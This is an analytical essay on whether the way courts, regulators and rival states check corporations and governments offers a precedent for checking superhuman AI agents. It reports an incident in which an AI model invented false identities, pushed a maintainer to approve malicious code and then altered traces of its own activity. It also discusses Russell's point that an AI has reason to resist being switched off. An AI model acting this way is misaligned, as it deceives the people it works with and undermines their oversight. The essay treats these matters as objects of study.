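# Corporations and states as precedents for institutions that check superhuman agents

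## Corporations and states as artificial agents, and what it takes to check one

A corporation can own land, sign contracts, sue people and stand trial for a crime. A state can also tax, imprison and wage war. Both can outlast the people who work for them, and law restrains them only in part. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat this history as a precedent. They argue that if courts, regulators and rival powers can hold such organisations to rules, institutions might do the same with AI systems that are more capable than people. Others see the same history as a warning, or doubt that it applies to machines. The dispute depends on what kind of thing an organisation is and how people have stopped one from breaking a rule.

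### What makes an organisation an agent

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the state an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection and that is bigger and stronger than any of them. He compared it to a human being, with officials as its joints, its members' riches as its strength, and laws as its reason and will. Reward and punishment are its nerves, because they move each official to do his duty. In *The Handover*, a history of states and corporations as artificial agents, Runciman (2023) interprets Hobbes as saying that the state has great power but is no more intelligent than its members.

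Since Hobbes, philosophers have tried to say exactly when a collection of people counts as an agent. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) sets three conditions. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs; it has states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals; and it can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs. This definition doesn't require a brain. A firm keeps some of its beliefs in databases and reports and the rest in the heads of its staff, its board interprets its goals, and its employees do the acting. List even suggests that such a firm is a special case of AI, running on social rather than electronic hardware.

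A *group agent* is an organisation that makes decisions and acts on them as one body. Firms, courts, churches and states qualify, but the pedestrians on a street do not. According to List, workers on strike do not qualify either, because each worker still decides individually even though they act together.

List draws on the social sciences to argue that organisations are agents in more than a figurative sense. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as pursuers of profit, and scholars of international relations have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. If the best explanations of an organisation's behaviour have to attribute goals and beliefs to the organisation as a whole, that is a provisional reason to think it really has them. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez disagreed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie,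 2026) describes his view that actions always begin in the members, and that the corporation only carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. On this view, a company has only "as-if" intentions because it has no mind in which intentions could literally reside.

This objection matters less for checking an organisation than it first appears to. A court can fine a company whose intentions are only "as if", and a regulator has to predict the same behaviour either way. But Velasquez stresses, and List accepts, that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members act, and this fact is important for what follows.

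Apple pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) takes this as proof that the company and the founder were different agents, though he concedes that there may be no such difference in a tiny firm. The episode shows that Apple was not Steve Jobs, but Apple could still have been nothing more than the managers who outnumbered him. A better test of whether an organisation is distinct from the people in it is a case in which its view is not the view of most of its members.

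### How a group can hold a view that most members reject

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take such a case from legal scholarship. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. The judges see the matter like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
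|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority votes in the bottom row contradict one another. The court holds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that the defendant is not liable. To avoid contradicting itself, the court needs a procedure. It can count only the votes on liability and find the defendant not liable. Or it can count the votes on the first two questions and apply the law to answer the third, which makes the defendant liable even though two of the three judges disagree.

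In List and Pettit's second example, a group can decide to do something that all its members oppose. Three workers who own their company vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these points, so each opposes the sacrifice. But each point has the support of two workers, so the company will make the sacrifice if it bases its decision on the majority votes on those points.

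These examples are constructed, so they don't show how often real boards and cabinets end up in this position. But List and Pettit prove that any voting procedure that resembles majority voting in certain respects can lead a group into the same kind of contradiction. A group that wants to stay consistent must therefore be ready to overrule its majority on either the conclusion or one of the premises. Earlier votes also constrain later ones. A political party that voted in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence must, in September, either accept the cuts elsewhere that those votes imply or reverse one of the votes.

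So a survey of the members' views will not reliably predict what the organisation will do. Punishing individuals will not always reach the source of a harm either. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a passenger ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the disaster. List proposes holding the company itself responsible as well, through its assets or its permission to operate.

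### Size and lifespan

These agents can be very large. Walmart, an American retailer that opened its first store in 1962, reports revenue of $713 billion for fiscal year 2026, about 2.1 million employees and more than 10,900 stores in 19 countries (Walmart 2026). If all its employees worked at once, they would take a little over two minutes to put in 80,000 hours, roughly what one person works in forty years of full-time employment.

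The federal government of the United States has operated under the same constitution since 1789. In fiscal year 2026 it spent $7.4 trillion and took in $5.4 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US fiscal 2026 deficit hit $2 trillion as spending topped $7.4 trillion* (2026). A person earning $100,000 a year would need 74 million years to earn what it spent that year. It can also borrow more than any individual can. The national debt is more than $40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026).

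Neither corporations nor states have a natural lifespan. Kuipers points out that a corporation can fail or be absorbed by a larger one, but it does not age, and it can survive the death of any member.

### AI agents and misalignment

Computer science textbooks define an agent broadly. Anything that takes in information from its environment and acts on that environment can qualify, including a sophisticated vending machine. The systems that worry people are a narrower class. Here, an *AI agent* means an AI system that pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. Given a task such as finding a weakness in a piece of software, it makes a plan, runs programs, reads the results and tries something else when the first attempt fails. Fourie notes that some theorists deny that current language models are agents, because they think real agency needs the self-maintaining organisation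 of a living thing. As with Velasquez's view of the corporation, this may be right about what these systems are, but it doesn't change their effects on other people's computers.

An agent is *misaligned* if it has goals that conflict with what the people affected want. This can happen without anyone programming a bad goal, because a system may pick up goals that help with the task it was given. Fourie cites an incident from 2026 as anecdotal evidence of this. During a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several false identities and tried to talk a maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered the traces of its earlier activity to make them look harmless. The incident shows an AI agent deceiving people in the course of a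 task without being instructed to, but a single incident does not establish that the model has lasting goals of its own.

The word also fits organisations. A factory that saves money by dumping waste in a river has a goal that conflicts with what people downstream want, and societies have had a long time to work out how to deal with such conflicts.

### The five steps of a check

A *check* is an arrangement that stops, punishes or reverses an agent's breach of a rule. When a check works through law, it has five steps:

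1. A rule exists.
2. Someone detects a breach of it.
3. Someone independent of the offender judges the breach.
4. The judge sets a sanction that hurts.
5. People carry the sanction out.

An ordinary pollution case from Scotland went through these steps. Devro makes collagen casings for sausages at a factory in Moodiesburn, and washing the animal hides produces a great deal of dirty water. Scottish regulations forbid a firm to discharge such water into a stream without authorisation; Devro was supposed to send it to the public sewer, within limits on volume and chemical content. In July 2021 a blocked sewer line on the site backed up, and untreated effluent spilled into the pipe that carried rainwater to a nearby burn. Members of the public noticed and complained. Officers of the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA) came out, saw the pollution and traced it to the factory. SEPA reported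 the matter to the public prosecutor, and in November 2025 Devro pleaded guilty at Airdrie Sheriff Court, which answers to neither the company nor the agency. SEPA's *Sausage casing firm fined £48,000 for polluting North Lanarkshire burn* (2026) records the penalty as £48,000 plus a surcharge of £3,600. Devro has since removed the drains that allowed the spill. The last step, enforcing the fine, is the least visible. If the company's staff refuse to pay, officers of the court have to collect the money.

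This was an easy case because the spill was an accident, the neighbours could see it, and the company, which made sausage casings, had no power over the sheriff. Even so, more than four years passed between the burn and the guilty plea.

Individual steps already become harder in cases not much more difficult than this one. Detection often depends on the offender. The charges against the water company Dŵr Cymru, which admitted to more than 800 breaches of its sewage permits, were based on monitoring data the company itself had collected and handed over, according to Natural Resources Wales' *Landmark case sees Dŵr Cymru Welsh Water fined £1.35m*. If the company had kept worse or false records, there might have been no case. The court also reduced the sanction on appeal, from £1.35 million to £120,000.

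Whether a sanction hurts depends on what the breach was worth to the offender. *Code Yellow* (Clark, 2026) reports an American case in which a mustard manufacturer agreed to pay $50,000 to settle allegations that it had discharged acidic pollutants on more than 1,700 days. That is less than $30 a day, although the company must also draw up a plan to stop the pollution, and the plan may well cost more than the payment. The refinery operator Essar Oil broke its permit limits at least 489 times between 2018 and 2020. A court fined it £800,000 in November 2026, or about £1,600 for each breach. By then the company had admitted to similar breaches in 2022 and 2023, for which it received no further punishment (Environment Agency, *Essar Oil fined £800,000 for exceeding permit limits 489 times*, 2026).

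All of these companies still faced legal action, and they accepted the outcome or appealed through the proper channels. More serious failures stop one of the steps from working at all. A firm can avoid detection by concealing its discharges, or find a gap in the wording of a rule that lets it pollute without committing a breach. In regulatory capture, an industry influences its regulator to serve the industry's interests, so inspectors stop looking or ask for little when they find a problem. In state capture, private interests shape the laws themselves. In what political scientists call a self-coup, a leader who already holds office lawfully seizes more power illegally, and can then get rid of the independent judge. A state with a strong enough army can lose its case and carry on because nobody can enforce the judgment.

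Just as a court needs people to enforce a rule in the fifth step, an organisation needs people to break one, and sometimes those people refuse. An AI agent may not need people, since List observes that AI systems, once running, can operate with little or no human input. Does the record of checking corporations and states then tell us anything about checking AI agents?

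## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in a Facebook thread that people were overestimating the danger of machines taking over. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, he said, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that designers would build in safeguards and change the robot's goals if they turned out badly. Societies have done similar things for millennia, he argued. They teach children how to behave, pass laws that give adults a reason not to steal, and even correct "super-human and super-intelligent entities, such as corporations and governments". He admitted that this last kind of correction "occasionally fails", and he thought such failures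 were a more immediate threat to human existence than AI. The thread is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

Written out in full, this reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Corporations and states are superhuman agents whose goals differ from ours.
2. Institutions have kept the harm they do tolerable.
3. AI agents resemble corporations and states in the respects that matter.
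4. So institutions could keep the harm done by AI agents tolerable too.

The conclusion is about what institutions could do, not what they will do. Premise 2 claims both that the harm has been tolerable and that institutions are the reason. If big organisations have done limited harm only because they are too clumsy to do more, their record is no evidence about whether institutions can check AI. To judge premise 3, we first need to know why the checks on organisations worked, because that determines which resemblances between organisations and AI matter.

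People on both sides of the dispute accept premise 1. In a talk for Edge, the computer designer Danny Hillis called corporations and nation states early intelligences, much more powerful than people in some ways and much weaker in others. He said they were already developing goals that do not necessarily match those of their creators, their owners or the people they influence. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), adds religions and cultures to the list. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) also treats corporations and governments as superhuman entities, and finds that law has a mixed record with them.

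Kuipers explains how a company can acquire a goal that nobody gave it. Companies that fail to gather and protect wealth tend to disappear, so those that remain behave as if they had a drive to survive. When a law threatens them, they spend money to influence the people who vote. He notes that a robot is different because people design it, and it may or may not have such a drive.

### Grace's more modest claim

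Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, uses corporations to make a different point. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she looks for gaps in the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster. One of her objections is that the argument "proves too much". To show this, she rewrites it with corporations in place of AI systems:

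1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is profitable, and an organisation that pursues goals inconsistently may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently.
2. The outcomes that corporations want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to seek control of everything. A bad goal, such as maximising revenue, can look useful until the corporation is strong enough to pursue it at society's expense. And even if people found a good goal, they would not know how to give it to a corporation reliably.
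3. A set of corporations with bad goals would take control of the future from people. They might do it fast, by inventing powerful technology or by making themselves smarter again and again. Or they might do it slowly, as their greater intelligence won them more and more money and power.

Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally think those problems will end the world, so something must be missing from the argument. She suggests that the people who make up corporations may be able to restrain them to some extent, or that corporations may not be smart enough or coherent enough to pose such a threat. But if one of these makes corporations safe, anyone making the argument about AI has to mention it and show that AI systems are different.

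Grace's claim is weaker than the argument from precedent, because it needs only the fact that corporations have not destroyed the world and no explanation of what stopped them. If committees were just too slow and quarrelsome to take over anything, the argument from precedent would fail, since courts and regulators would have had little to do with the result. Grace's point would still stand, because the standard argument would have left out slowness and quarrelling. She considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

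The rewritten argument seems weakest at its second step. Grace describes corporations as having goals that are clearly not aligned with human goals but overlap with them enough that many people are glad corporations exist. The goals overlap because corporations need people. A supermarket chain that pursues only profit still has to stock food that people will buy and pay wages that people will accept. Anyone who thinks AI is more dangerous than corporations therefore has to explain why AI agents would not need people in the same way, or would stop needing them.

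### Governments are a harder case

The governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company, so if danger grows with power, we should examine governments. Their record is much worse than that of companies. During the Second World War the German state murdered about six million Jews. Several governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and come close to using them against one another, most famously during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

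The third step of Grace's rewritten argument becomes much less absurd if it is about governments instead of corporations. A nuclear war would be a fast disaster, though it would probably leave survivors, and dictatorships have gradually taken control of whole societies. No government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, but new technology could change either fact. Grace can still answer that even governments have produced nothing like an empty universe, but our coexistence with nuclear-armed states is a less comforting precedent than our coexistence with Walmart.

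Corporations may also owe their better record to governments. Runciman told the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*, 2023) that even the most powerful companies today lack an army and a currency, which states have kept for themselves. He said that when Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a currency called Libra, the US Treasury stopped it. The East India Company, a British trading corporation, did have an army and used it to conquer much of India. So the milder record of modern companies partly reflects how large agents behave when a much more powerful one oversees them. States have no such overseer. The corporate record is therefore the better guide if AI agents remain weaker than the governments that try to check them. If they become stronger, the record of states is more relevant, and even that may be too optimistic.

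### Russell's opposite reading

In the Facebook thread, LeCun claimed that existential threats to humanity have to be designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody created the corporation to endanger the human race. He wrote that the fossil-fuel companies began planning for global warming five decades earlier and ran a campaign that "outwitted the rest of the human race", winning in the real world even though they lost the academic argument. In an interview in the NZ Herald, he suggested thinking of the industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising its profit, and concluded that "it has won".

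Russell added an example from a meeting he had just attended on controlling the climate. The participants agreed that developing methods of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth was too dangerous, mainly because they expected fossil-fuel companies to use the existence of such methods as an argument for burning more carbon. Unexpected side effects worried them less. If they were right, the industry had become so strong that people were giving up a possible remedy because they feared its response.

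The sausage-casing company in Scotland was punished for breaking a rule. The fossil-fuel companies were mostly selling a legal product, so on Russell's account the check failed at its first step, because the industry's campaign helped to prevent strict rules. Courts, inspectors and fines cannot stop conduct that no rule forbids. But "outwitted" overstates the companies' role. Billions of people wanted cheap fuel, and many governments owned oil companies or taxed them heavily, so politicians would have found it hard to raise the price of petrol even without a campaign.

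LeCun's own example of a corporation with a bad objective was Facebook. It once chose what to show people by maximising clicks, and later by using the time they spent in the app, but it dropped both measures when the side effects became clear. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of a mistake being corrected. Russell drew the opposite lesson, because clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users, inside a profit-seeking company that outsiders cannot switch off.

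The two men agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether corrections will come soon enough. A company can change how it ranks posts in an afternoon, although the effects of the old ranking may linger. Carbon dioxide, however, stays in the air for centuries after the law changes. LeCun's method of watching for bad effects and then adjusting the incentives suits harms that people can notice early and undo later, but it protects poorly against harms that become permanent before people agree they are happening.

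### What "tolerable" means

Futurists use the word "Singularity" for a moment when machines change human life beyond recognition. Runciman argues that this has already happened once, in what he calls the First Singularity. The machines were modern states and corporations, which spread from the seventeenth century because people could copy their design elsewhere. Economies that had barely grown for millennia began to grow rapidly, and life expectancy more than doubled. But states and corporations also brought global wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage. Runciman adds that they have the power to kill everyone, though "it hasn't happened yet".

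Whether such a record is tolerable depends on the standard. By the lowest standard, survival, institutions have succeeded so far. But people can survive and still have very bad lives. Kuipers, who considers the risk of a robot takeover very small, describes a future in which corporations come to dominate people. He writes that humans would face subjugation but, like chickens and dairy cows, would not face extinction.

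A more demanding standard is that people are better off with these agents than without them. Runciman's figures on growth and life expectancy support this for the average person today, but not for a Congolese villager under Belgian colonial rule, who suffered the harms and saw almost none of the benefits. Averages also give little weight to rare events, which account for most of the danger from nuclear weapons.

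People could also ask whether they still have control, meaning that they can change the rules when an agent does harm. Kuipers raises this question about corporations, which exist only because of human laws but have become powerful enough to influence those laws. He does not think defeat is inevitable. Grace writes that humans can keep the problems caused by corporations under control "for some definition of 'under control'".

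"Tolerable" has to mean the same thing in premise 2 and in the conclusion. If it allows for two world wars and several genocides, the record of states may meet the standard. But then the conclusion is only that institutions could limit AI agents to harm on that scale, which nobody would find reassuring. If "tolerable" means something people would willingly accept from a new technology, the conclusion would be reassuring, but the record of states does not support it.

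### Only survivors can consult the record

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and no nuclear war has ended civilisation. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 81, or about 44%. If the yearly chance had been only 0.1%, it would be about 92%. So civilisation's survival was only about twice as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one. Someone who started out thinking the two risks equally likely should still give the higher one a chance of about one in three.

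Even this may overstate the evidence. Nobody would be left to record a war that killed everyone, so anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the yearly risk of such a war was 1% or 0.1%. On one view, survivors therefore can't use their survival to judge which figure is right. Others reply with the philosopher John Leslie's story of a prisoner who lives because fifty marksmen fire at him and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers have not settled this dispute. But even if the prisoner's reasoning is sound, 81 years of survival is only weak evidence, favoring the lower risk by two to one.

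Disasters that leave survivors are better evidence, because people can count them afterwards. They include the world wars, famines and nuclear near misses, and they are less reassuring than the fact that humanity still exists. The same bias exists on a smaller scale. States have destroyed many of the societies they conquered, so anyone who asks people today whether the harm was tolerable hears only from survivors and their descendants.

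Survivorship also affects how institutions improve. Kuipers thinks competition may eventually favour corporations that behave responsibly and make one another do the same. But he writes that evolution works by killing off the failures, and that it is slow and painful. Lawmaking often works in a similar way, with rules written after a disaster, so it requires that someone survive to write them.

### Whether law deserves the credit

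The economist Robin Hanson argues that law can protect people from agents who do not share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he reports that when he asked his students what kind of robots they would want in future, most wanted weak ones that people could easily kill. At a workshop a few days earlier, two dozen experts had mostly agreed that the important thing was for robots to have the right values. Hanson thinks both groups overlooked the importance of law. He argues that someone who had to move to another country would look for a place where they could earn a living without fear of robbery or murder, rather than look for one full of short, sickly people or check what its citizens say in surveys about values.

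Hanson applies this to robots in two stages. At first, when robots are not vastly more capable than people, both sides gain from trade, and people should want robots to be as capable as possible, provided they obey the law. Later, when people have few useful skills left to offer, they would be like retirees abroad, living on their savings and needing the robots only to respect their property. He expects this to work if the robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves. His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, makes clear that he does not think robots are harmless. He recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and share institutions, so that alliances form across the divide.

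In this picture, the sharing protects people. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains why it might work without any kindness. In a group where no member is stronger than all the others combined, anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority. They have to do it in secret, because the people they approach could report the plot and have it punished. Even a successful plot sets a precedent, so the robbers have to worry about being robbed later themselves. But an agent that is stronger than everyone else together does not need to recruit anybody.

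Retirees have a further protection that Hanson's comparison leaves out. Young workers have reason to keep pensions because they will be old one day and probably have living parents, whereas a robot will never become an elderly human. A commenter on Hanson's essay raised another problem: people most fear a single robot power that no one can resist, so any law that protects them must also prevent power from becoming centralised.

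It is also hard to tell how much of today's peace is due to law. Most people would not want to rob their grandparents even if it were legal. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore suggests looking at people whom the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. If they are safer than they would be without law, then law is giving them protection that sympathy does not. The essay offers a guess that they usually are safer, but no systematic evidence.

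Organisations raise the same difficulty. According to Kuipers, law enforces only part of what people owe one another, and social pressure enforces much of the rest through shame and guilt. A corporation probably cannot feel either, but its employees can, and he hopes companies can learn to use their employees' moral sense. To the extent that they already do, premise 2 holds partly because employees have consciences. This weakens the argument from precedent unless AI agents have something that serves the same function.

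### Whether AI agents are similar enough

LeCun expects controlling AI systems to be "much, much easier" than controlling people and their organisations, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while law can only give a company outside reasons to behave, such as the threat of a fine. If a system became clever enough to defeat attempts to set its objectives, he thinks people could build an equally powerful system to set them. Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher in the thread, agreed that people have more control over machines than over one another. But he was less confident about using one AI system to supervise another, because systems trained to judge other systems' output tend to have biases of their own.

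Direct access to an AI system's objective helps only if people know what objective to set and can tell whether the change worked. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, points out that people can trace a corporation's decisions to its human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. An investigator can question a company's managers and read their emails, but engineers may have every number inside an AI system and still not know why it acted as it did.

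Bengio worried mainly about the growing power of agents. When agents were weak, he wrote, a bad law or a badly chosen objective did limited, local damage. As organisations and tools become more powerful and intelligent, they can more easily exploit the gap between a rule and its purpose, each mistake does more harm, and society has less warning and less time to react.

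## In what sense corporations and states are superhuman

People who call corporations and states superhuman mean that they are better than individuals at some things, not everything. A company can design a jet engine, but it may take three months to answer a letter. The kind of superiority matters to the argument from precedent, because institutions that have coped with very large opponents have not necessarily coped with very fast or clever ones.

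### Bostrom's three kinds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways in which a mind could greatly exceed ours. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* is made up of many smaller minds working together. A *quality superintelligence* thinks at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, compares these to the ways one baker might be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes.

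Corporations come closest to collective superintelligence, according to AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. A state can likewise run schools, courts and an army at the same time. But neither strictly meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* reproduces. It requires performance that "vastly outstrips" any current cognitive system across many very general domains, and today's organisations are themselves current systems.

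Hiring more people does not make anyone think faster. A company could not write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it had. A company can sometimes appear to react as quickly as a person does, because an employee thinking at the usual speed is reacting on its behalf. If someone steals chewing gum from Target, an American retailer, an employee can try to stop the thief at once. *Superintelligence 5* points out that the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it set up the procedures that put the employee there.

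It is harder to say whether an organisation can think better thoughts than its members. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein managed to do. This claim is untested, and one commenter replied that organising ordinary minds cleverly enough might produce the depth of a greater mind.

### Airliners, Go and chess

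Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that whether a corporation is superhuman at a task depends on whether people can divide up the work. Boeing's best airliner is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone, because many engineers can work on the wings, engines and electronics at the same time. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to win at the board game Go in 2010, before computers mastered it, the company would not have played much better than its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion.

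In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part as the World Team, which played whichever move got the most votes. Microsoft hosted the game, set up a discussion forum and appointed four strong teenage players as advisers. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

Arbital takes Kasparov's victory over the World as a sign that numbers add little in such games. In *Kasparov versus the World*, the physicist Michael Nielsen draws nearly the opposite lesson. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten a crowd of internet voters in 1996, but Kasparov said he had never put so much effort into a game. Nielsen credits the difference to coordination. Irina Krush, a fifteen-year-old adviser, gathered the best ideas from the forum and from several grandmasters. She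 kept a public tree of possible moves and replies so that people did not waste time on lines that others had already refuted. Her suggestion for the tenth move was new to chess, and the team followed her advice on every move from then until the fiftieth. Later computer analysis showed that the World could have forced a draw as late as its 54th move.

Some chess players who commented on Nielsen's essay doubted that the crowd deserved much credit. They thought Kasparov had really played Krush and a few grandmasters, who had a day to think about each move. One of them estimated that Kasparov's rating was 300 to 400 points above Krush's, which means she would normally score 9 to 15 points in a hundred games against him. Kasparov also had help from advisers and computers, and he was reading the World Team's forum. One game cannot settle the matter, but this one is consistent with the view that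 good organisation can make a group much more capable than most of its members, and perhaps more capable than all of them, without making it far more capable than the best individuals alive.

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* collects several laboratory studies that suggest the same. In 1932 Shaw found that groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, partly because members rejected one another's wrong suggestions. In 1952 Taylor and Faust had people play a version of twenty questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. The groups were tiny and the tasks short, so we can infer little from them about a firm with two million employees, except that adding people does not automatically make a group more intelligent.

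### The arithmetic of working in sequence

Suppose a job would take one person 100 days. For 20 of those days, each step depends on the result of the step before, so nobody can start early. Any number of people can share the other 80 days' work. With *n* people, the job then takes 20 + 80/*n* days:

| Who does the job | Days needed | Times faster than one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 100 | 1 |
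| 10 people | 28 | 3.6 |
| 100 people | 20.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 million people | just over 20 | just under 5 |
| 1 mind, ten times as fast | 10 | 10 |
| 100 minds, ten times as fast | 2.08 | 48 |

If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can speed up the job by a factor of 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), which never exceeds 1/*s*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If a fifth of the work is sequential, the job can go at most five times faster, however many people work on it. The formula overestimates the speedup for organisations, because it assumes that dividing the work and combining the results takes no time, while real teams spend a good part of their time in meetings.

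A faster mind avoids this limit because it also speeds up the sequential steps. One mind that thinks ten times as fast as a person would beat a million people at this job. It would still have to wait for processes that don't depend on thinking, such as concrete setting or a patient responding to a drug.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compares a company to a computer disk sent by post, which can carry an enormous amount of data but takes days to deliver the first byte. A company can likewise do a great deal of work but is slow to respond to anything new. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of what makes companies controllable, since even governments can sometimes move fast enough to deal with them. If he is right, institutions succeed in checking companies partly because companies are slow, a weakness that a fast AI agent would not share.

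### Having good ideas and recognising them

The work of devising a strategy is hard to divide among many people, but a group can ask everyone for suggestions and choose the best. Miles built a toy model of how much this helps. If the quality of one person's ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, about two-thirds of the ideas score between 80 and 120. If the group always picks the best idea, its choice will average about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. Miles's own simulation reached only about 135 with a thousand people, as would happen if ideas varied about half as much. In both cases, each tenfold increase in staff adds less than the one before.

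Even this model overestimates companies. Colleagues with similar training tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to recognise the best one. Miles gives the example of a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. A commentator thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake, but it contributed a lot to AlphaGo's win. If an employee had suggested that move to a committee of good human players, the committee would almost certainly have rejected it.

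This limit helps the people who check organisations. A company may hide its plans, but investigators who obtain the documents can usually understand them, because other people had to understand them first. Arbital similarly argues that because companies consist of people, they rarely do things that no outsider could have thought of, unless their researchers have discovered something secret.

### Organisations pursue their goals badly

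Companies are also less single-minded than the word "agent" suggests. An executive may pass up a crime for fear of prison, even if the company would come out ahead. Arbital argues that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and that outsiders can often see a better way for a company to reach its own goals. For example, a commenter on AI Impacts' page points out that share prices often jump when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had noticed a mistake the company went on making for years.

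Companies also do little to improve how they think. Some have let employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, and the odds can be good forecasts. According to Arbital, very few companies do this, perhaps because the forecasts embarrass overconfident managers. Most of a company's thinking happens in its employees' brains, which it cannot redesign. An AI system could in principle work on its own code, and each improvement might make the next one easier.

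Arbital overstates the contrast between companies and AI a little. Double-entry bookkeeping, the telephone and the spreadsheet all made companies think better, although these tools arrived over centuries, and competitors and tax inspectors soon had them too. Arbital also compares companies with an extreme hypothetical machine whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips and which may be far ahead of every rival. Companies differ less from an ordinary AI agent.

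### Power that does not come from intelligence

Defenders of the precedent can reply that people fear the Chinese state for its money, soldiers and allies, not for how well it thinks. Institutions have long experience with opponents that are powerful in these ways.

Grace gives this reply its best support. She imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average 21st-century American, who can have drinks delivered from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to the society around him. Even within one society, intelligence seems to give only a limited advantage. Grace cites rough estimates that someone with an IQ of 130 earns about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than the average person. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also matter, and an AI system may begin with none of them. On this view, a brilliant AI agent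 that cannot own property and nobody trusts could be easier to check than an oil company.

Grace also warns against expecting one clever machine to match the work of a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. An AI system somewhat smarter than von Neumann should not be able to do the same work alone in an afternoon.

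This is a strong reply to worries about a single, slightly superhuman machine, but a weaker one to worries about a large number of them. Grace herself writes that only a society-scale entity is likely to produce society-scale achievements, and that AI systems would probably be very good at coordinating. AI developers can now assemble thousands of capable AI agents to work on one problem, which nobody could do when she wrote this in 2022.

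### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents found the answer in September 2026. OpenAI divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. When nearly 100 agents solved an easier version of the problem in about 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents over from other projects and showed them the solution. It also used an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

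About 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof that the flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

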